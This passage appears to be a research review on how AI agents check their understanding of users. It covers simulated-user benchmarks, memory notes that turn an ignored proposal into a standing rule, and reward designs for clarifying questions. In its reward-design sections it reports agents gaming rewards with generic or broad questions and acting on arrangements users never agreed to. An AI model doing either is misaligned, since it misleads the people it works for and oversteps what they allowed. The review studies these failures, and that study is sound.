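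These comparisons used a score that also counts the user's effort:

score = share of goals met × (messages from the real user + 1) / (messages from the simulated user + 1)

Neither count includes the opening request. If an agent meets 80% of the goals but needs seven messages where the real session needed four, it scores 0.8 × 5/8, or 50%. The score counts a one-word reply and a long explanation as equal effort.

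Kim and colleagues used it to rank five models on 58 tasks. GPT-6 Sol came first and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fourth on tasks where every request was predictable from the start. They swapped places on tasks where some requests arose from events during the work, such as a failed test. Each model attempted each task only once, so the exact order is uncertain, but the swap suggests that following a complete request and adapting to a developing one are partly separate skills.

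SWE-WhatIf's simulated user isn't fully realistic either. In 52% of its replays, it asked for work the real user never requested. When 16 developers read replays of their own sessions, they marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them, and 13% as unlike them. Three developers said it kept insisting on something they would have let go.

### What memory does to an agreement

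A repaired misunderstanding can return in the next conversation. Agents that work with someone for months usually don't reread every old exchange. Instead, a memory program extracts short notes from each conversation and later retrieves the few that seem relevant. A note can record what someone proposed but omit whether the other person agreed.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that offers to decline future sales pitches without asking first. One user accepts, while another changes the subject. Both conversations can produce the note "decline sales pitches", so weeks later the assistant may decline a pitch for a user who never agreed to this.

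Their October study tests agents on 160 such proposals, placed in histories of 18 conversations. Each proposal has versions in which the user accepts it, ignores it, revises it or limits it to certain situations, and one in which the assistant never makes it. An agent gets a point for sensitivity only if it acts on the accepted proposal and asks about the ignored one. Tossing a coin to choose between acting and asking would earn 25%. With four memory programs and four small models, scores ranged from 0% to 23%. Giving the models the whole conversation history didn't help; they scored between 3% and 14%.

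Some of these failures were probably needless questions. The model Qwen3.8-Flash, using the memory program Mem0, acted on only 26% of the ignored proposals but got 13% of the pairs right, so it must often have failed to act on proposals the user had accepted, most likely by asking about them again.

More complete notes could make the problem worse. When Chen and colleagues added the text of the assistant's proposals to that model's memory, it acted on 53% of the ignored ones. Recording whether the user had accepted each proposal was far more useful. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, a DeepSeek model scored 7% when given only the proposals and 73% when also given their status. In two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, 86% to 100% of the ignored proposals that remained in memory were stored as confirmed information or facts about the user.

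Chen and colleagues propose a "grounding layer" that keeps a separate record of each arrangement, checks it before any consequential action, and consults the original conversation if the record may be incomplete. This resembles the separate stores for private inferences and accepted facts that İnan and colleagues recommend. For the quarterly report, the record might look like this:

| Arrangement | Who proposed it | User's response | Where it applies |
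|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters follow the fiscal year | Agent | "Yes" | All quarterly reports |
| Leave out customer names | User | Not needed | Reports to the board |
| Subtract refunds | Agent | None | Nowhere yet |

With the full history available, the layer raised sensitivity from 6% to 56% for DeepSeek and from 13% to 49% for Qwen. With the memory program LangMem, it cut unauthorised actions from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek and from 44% to 8% for Qwen. The check before acting may explain much of this. Chen and colleagues compared the layer with a version that made similar checks but kept no record. Keeping the record clearly helped DeepSeek but not Qwen.

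Real conversations are harder to record this way because people often agree without saying so. In a collection of chatbot conversations, Chen and colleagues found that users ignored 24% of the assistant's proposals and accepted 41% only implicitly, and the agents they tested reacted to both kinds of response in much the same way. If the user reads "I'll subtract refunds from now on" and replies by asking for a bigger font, the agent can record the refund rule as a stated assumption. That is enough for the next draft but not for figures that go to the board.

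## Training agents to check understanding

An agent that guesses which months the user means may be doing what its training rewarded. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings and partly on automatic scores for finished tasks, and both can discourage them from asking questions.

Raters usually read a conversation and rank several possible next replies. A finished quarterly report looks more helpful to them than "Do you mean fiscal quarters?" because they never see the better report that the question would have led to. Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect this is why models so often assume one reading of an ambiguous request (*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, 2024).

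Automatic scores have a different problem. Trinh and colleagues point out that an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly scores the same as one that asked about it. If nobody can answer questions during training, asking earns no reward, so even a guess with a 10% chance of success scores better on average. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) makes a similar conjecture about science problems, that guessing and checking is always better than giving up when only the final answer counts.

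When training includes someone who can answer the agent's questions, asking can earn a higher score than guessing. If the agent guesses correctly 70% of the time and a reply would tell it the right answer, asking raises its average score from 0.7 to 1. But an agent that almost never asks has very few examples from which to learn this.

### Rating a question by what it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi proposed a remedy that later methods have extended, which is to rate a question by the conversation that follows it. They applied it to short factual questions:

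1. The model writes six clarification questions and one direct answer.
2. Simulated users reply to each question. There is one user for each correct answer that human annotators had found.
3. The model uses each reply to answer that user.
4. A question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. The direct answer gets a score in the same way.
5. Preference training moves the model towards the higher-scoring replies. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

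Suppose one simulated user means calendar quarters and another means fiscal quarters. Writing the report immediately will satisfy only one of them, so it scores 50%. Asking "Which months?" lets the agent write the right report for both, so it scores 100%. If the agent asks "Would you like a chart?", it still has to guess the months, so that question also scores 50%, and the tie is broken in favor of writing the report immediately.

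With three small open models that always asked for clarification, this training raised answer scores by 4 to 6 points out of 100 compared with training on ratings of single replies. A version of Llama 2 that could choose when to ask did so on 56% of questions and scored 24.3, while asking on the same share at random scored 23.4. Its choices matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 54% of the time, compared with 52% for random choice. The method therefore taught models to ask better clarifying questions but little about which requests were ambiguous.

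### Simulating the rest of the conversation

One question and one reply are enough for a factual query, but writing a document can take many turns. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations:

1. The model writes several possible replies at some point in a conversation.
2. For each reply, the model and a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and computing cost.
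3. The method scores each whole conversation, including the simulated turns.
4. A reply's reward is its average score over the simulated continuations.
5. Training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

The score for a conversation is:

score = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement

Task success measures how well the final product matches the user's goal, such as whether code passes its tests. The second term penalises text the user has to read or write, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. A language model rates engagement from 0 to 1.

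In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The original model's code also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. CollabLLM asked about such choices first. The code scored higher than the question on a reward for immediate helpfulness. Both scored zero on a reward for immediate task success, because the code was wrong and the question wasn't code. The question scored much higher than the code only on a reward that accounted for later turns in the conversation.

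In simulated tests, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised its share of correct maths answers from 11.0% to 16.5%. A prompt that encouraged questions raised it only to 12.5%. On a separate test of ambiguity, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants: the original model, the same model with the prompt, or CollabLLM. Each conversation lasted at least eight turns. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and 57% of its users rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39% for the original model. CollabLLM's users also spent 10.4% less time than users of the original model and 15.6% less than users of the prompted model.

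The prompted model often asked unnecessary questions, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". CollabLLM had a milder form of this problem, and one of its users had to repeat information.

### Giving each question its own reward

Simple forms of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, score the conversation as a whole, so a useful question and a redundant one in the same conversation get equal credit. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, tested one such method, GRPO, on a shopping game in which the agent had to work out which item a customer meant. The starting model had learned to imitate ideal play. When a request needed two questions, it asked exactly two and then named the right item in 86% of cases. After GRPO training, the average over five runs was 66%, and in one run the model mostly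 stopped asking a second question.

CIGAsk, a method from September 2026, rewards each question separately. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measure how much the user's reply helps a frozen model, a copy that doesn't change during training, to predict the correct answer:

information gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | same conversation without the reply)

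If the frozen model gives the correct sales total a probability of 20% without the reply and 80% with it, the gain is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 using natural logarithms. CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3, so this question scores about 0.42. A question scores zero if the reply doesn't change the probability.

Information gain can't teach an agent that it should have asked, because an attempt without a question has no gain to measure. CIGAsk therefore adds a separate reward for judging when to ask, based on labels that mark each training request as ambiguous or clear:

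| Request | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The agent also earns up to 1 point for its final answer, depending on how many words it shares with the correct one. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about financial tables, such as one that asks for an amount without giving the year. GPT-4o played the user. They then removed each reward in turn:

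| Rewards used | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer and when to ask | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The first row shows that a reward for the final answer taught the model little about asking questions, even with a user available. The reward for asking at the right time most affected how often the model asked, while the reward for information gain made its questions more useful.

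The full method still asked many needless questions. About 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so in 100 requests the model would ask for clarification on 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones. The same method led to far fewer needless questions when Li and colleagues applied it to Google's Gemma 2 model, which asked for clarification on 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones, with an answer score of 0.774. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

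### Information gain about the user's goal

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (ICML 2026) uses a similar reward but trains a separate small model, the "clarifier", to ask the questions. Each time a customer-service agent calls a software tool, the clarifier can then ask the user something or stay silent.

| | CIGAsk | ICML method |
|---|---|---|
| What the reply should make more likely | The correct answer | A written statement of the user's goal |
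| Which model measures this | A frozen copy | The clarifier itself, as it trains |
| How it learns when to ask | A separate reward based on labels | Silence earns zero, and a distracting question can earn less |

The ICML method doesn't need labels for ambiguity, which makes it easier to apply to new tasks. However, it requires the user's true goal, which developers know in a simulation but can rarely get from logs of real conversations.

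The two methods differ in whether the scoring model stays frozen during training. When Li and colleagues let the model in training score its own questions, CIGAsk's answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and the model asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests. In the ICML experiment, the clarifier scored its own questions and its reward rose steadily. A frozen scoring model seems safer, but these results don't show that every method needs one.

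Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised average task success from 23.6% to 27.3% and asked 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model more than four times its size asked 2.6 questions per task and left success at 23.0%. The test had only 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, so a difference of a few points can reflect the results of just a few tasks.

The agents' other weaknesses limited how much asking questions could help. One agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with vague instructions, 17.8% with the clarifier, and 18.0% when it had the user's full intent from the start. The clarifier produced nearly all the improvement that full intent did, but the agent still failed more than four tasks in five.

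### Training on gaps that appear during the work

Trinh and colleagues also used HiL-Bench to train an agent. They based the reward on the two parts of Ask-F1, precision and recall:

- A question earns 0.3 if it targets one of the task's gaps, and loses 0.1 if it is irrelevant or repeats a question about a gap the agent has already resolved.
- At the end, the agent earns the share of gaps it asked about.

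Suppose a task has four gaps, and the agent asks five questions, three of which target different gaps. It earns 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 3/4, or 1.45.

The researchers trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 120 tasks in each domain and tested it on another 30. Precision and recall improved on the new tasks in both coding and database work. The model also completed more tasks, although it wasn't rewarded for completing them. Training only on database tasks improved the model's questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, but less than training in the same domain did.

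Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty that it can't resolve alone. That is plausible, but the two domains use the same question tool and simulated colleague, and a model could improve in both by learning that HiL-Bench tasks always have something missing. Testing the trained model on complete requests would help distinguish the two explanations.

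### When the reward favours questions as such

Rewarding a model for asking at the right time doesn't ensure that it asks a good question. Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without information gain, keeping the reward for when to ask in both cases. Both versions asked at similar rates, but without information gain, the model's answers after asking were almost always wrong.

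Models can also learn to ask the same generic question whatever the request. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which trains models to clarify software tasks, calls this template collapse. A question such as "What is the expected behaviour?" isn't redundant for any one task, so a penalty for redundancy doesn't prevent such questions. The method also rewards questions for being diverse, answerable and relevant to the task, and gives these three qualities and non-redundancy equal weight.

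Even information gain may be open to abuse. *InfoPO* (2026) warns that an agent could ask broad questions that draw long replies, and that these replies could change what it does next without supplying the missing facts.

*When and What to Ask* (2026) uses penalties to keep agents from staying silent or asking questions endlessly. An agent loses 2 points for answering too early, 0.8 for a question that covers nothing on a list of missing items, and 2 for still asking on the last turn. It earns 0.8 for a question that covers at least one missing item and 1 for a question that covers them all. The higher reward for covering every item could encourage long compound questions, which Pu and colleagues found to be the most common fault in agents' questions.

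### When the simulated user is too helpful

If a simulated user reveals the whole goal in response to "Can you tell me more?", an agent can get a high reward without learning what to ask. The ICML method therefore trains agents with a simulated user that gives information only when a question is specific and relevant. CIGAsk's simulated user pushes back against vague questions and keeps its replies under 20 words.

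A simulated user can also hint at the answer. In Zhang, Knox and Choi's experiment, asking for clarification raised Llama 2's score from 25 to 38 even on questions with only one correct answer. They take this to mean that clarification can help a model answer a clear question correctly. But the simulated users knew the answer they were hoping for. Although the researchers removed replies that stated it, the remaining replies could still hint at it, which a real person who didn't know the answer couldn't do.

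Strictness also has a drawback, because an agent trained with a user who answers only narrow questions has little reason to ask an open one such as "What is the report for?" This is true even when a real user's answer could be very useful.

Wrong replies from a simulated user harm training more than terse ones. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user, CIGAsk's answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677. The 3-billion-parameter model's reply matched the user's intent in only one of the eight cases checked. A 7-billion-parameter model's replies matched it in all eight, and training with that model gave almost the same results as training with GPT-4o.

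### When the cost of a question is wrong

Training builds in an assumption about how much a question burdens the user. Khebour and Krishnaswamy give the agent 1 point for choosing the right item and deduct 1 for a wrong one and 0.1 for each question. A mistake scores 2 points less than a correct choice. Under the simple rule that weighs a question's benefit against its penalty, the agent should ask a question that would settle the matter unless it is at least 95% sure. If a question burdened a busy user as much as a 1-point penalty, the agent should ask only when it is less than 50% sure. An agent trained with the lower penalty would ask that user far too often.

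The other rewards contain similar but less obvious assumptions. CIGAsk's rewards for when to ask favour asking whenever the agent thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the request is ambiguous. In HiL-Bench's training, if a task has four gaps, a new question is worth asking when it has more than about a 15% chance of revealing one the agent hasn't found. Neither threshold changes with the harm a mistake would do, so an agent would ask as readily about the colour of a table heading as about an email to the board.

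However, increasing a reward for asking doesn't always produce more questions. When Li and colleagues raised CIGAsk's reward for when to ask from 0.3 to 0.5, the model asked about fewer ambiguous requests and fewer clear ones, and its answer score fell to 0.703. Developers therefore have to test how a setting affects behaviour as well as calculate its expected effect.

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a model across many combinations of penalties for each question and each word, and tells it the penalties each time. Average reward improved at every combination tested. A developer could then set high penalties for a user in a meeting and low ones for a user who is watching the chat, without retraining the model.

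### What tests with people have confirmed

Like CollabLLM, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) tested its training method with real users. To train the model, the researchers removed up to 15 details from detailed descriptions of photographs and rewarded the model for the share it recovered by questioning a simulated user. Training raised recovery from 28% to 78% when the model could ask one question per missing detail. It made almost no difference when the model couldn't ask anything, so the model had learned to ask better questions, not just to guess better.

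In a preregistered study, 76 people then completed 456 sessions. Each person saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The trained assistant produced significantly closer matches than the original model and took fewer questions and less total time. The time saving is encouraging because the trained assistant had asked simulated users longer questions than the original model did, and longer questions could have taken more time to answer.

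Both assistants kept asking until the person stopped them, so the study shows that training improved the model's questions, but not that it improved its judgement of when to ask. In simulations where the trained model could choose when to stop, it did so too early, and the share of details it recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower. Training with impatient simulated users didn't clearly prepare it for them.

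The gains reported for CIGAsk, the ICML method, HiL-Bench's training, and Zhang, Knox and Choi's method all come from tests with simulated users. The two studies with people measured different things. CollabLLM's participants rated their documents and the conversation, which doesn't show directly whether the assistant understood what they wanted. M R and colleagues measured how closely results matched a target, but their participants could see exactly what they were aiming for, which few real users can. In neither study did people delegate work to an agent that could send an email or change a file, so neither tested whether training prevents the most harmful misunderstandings.
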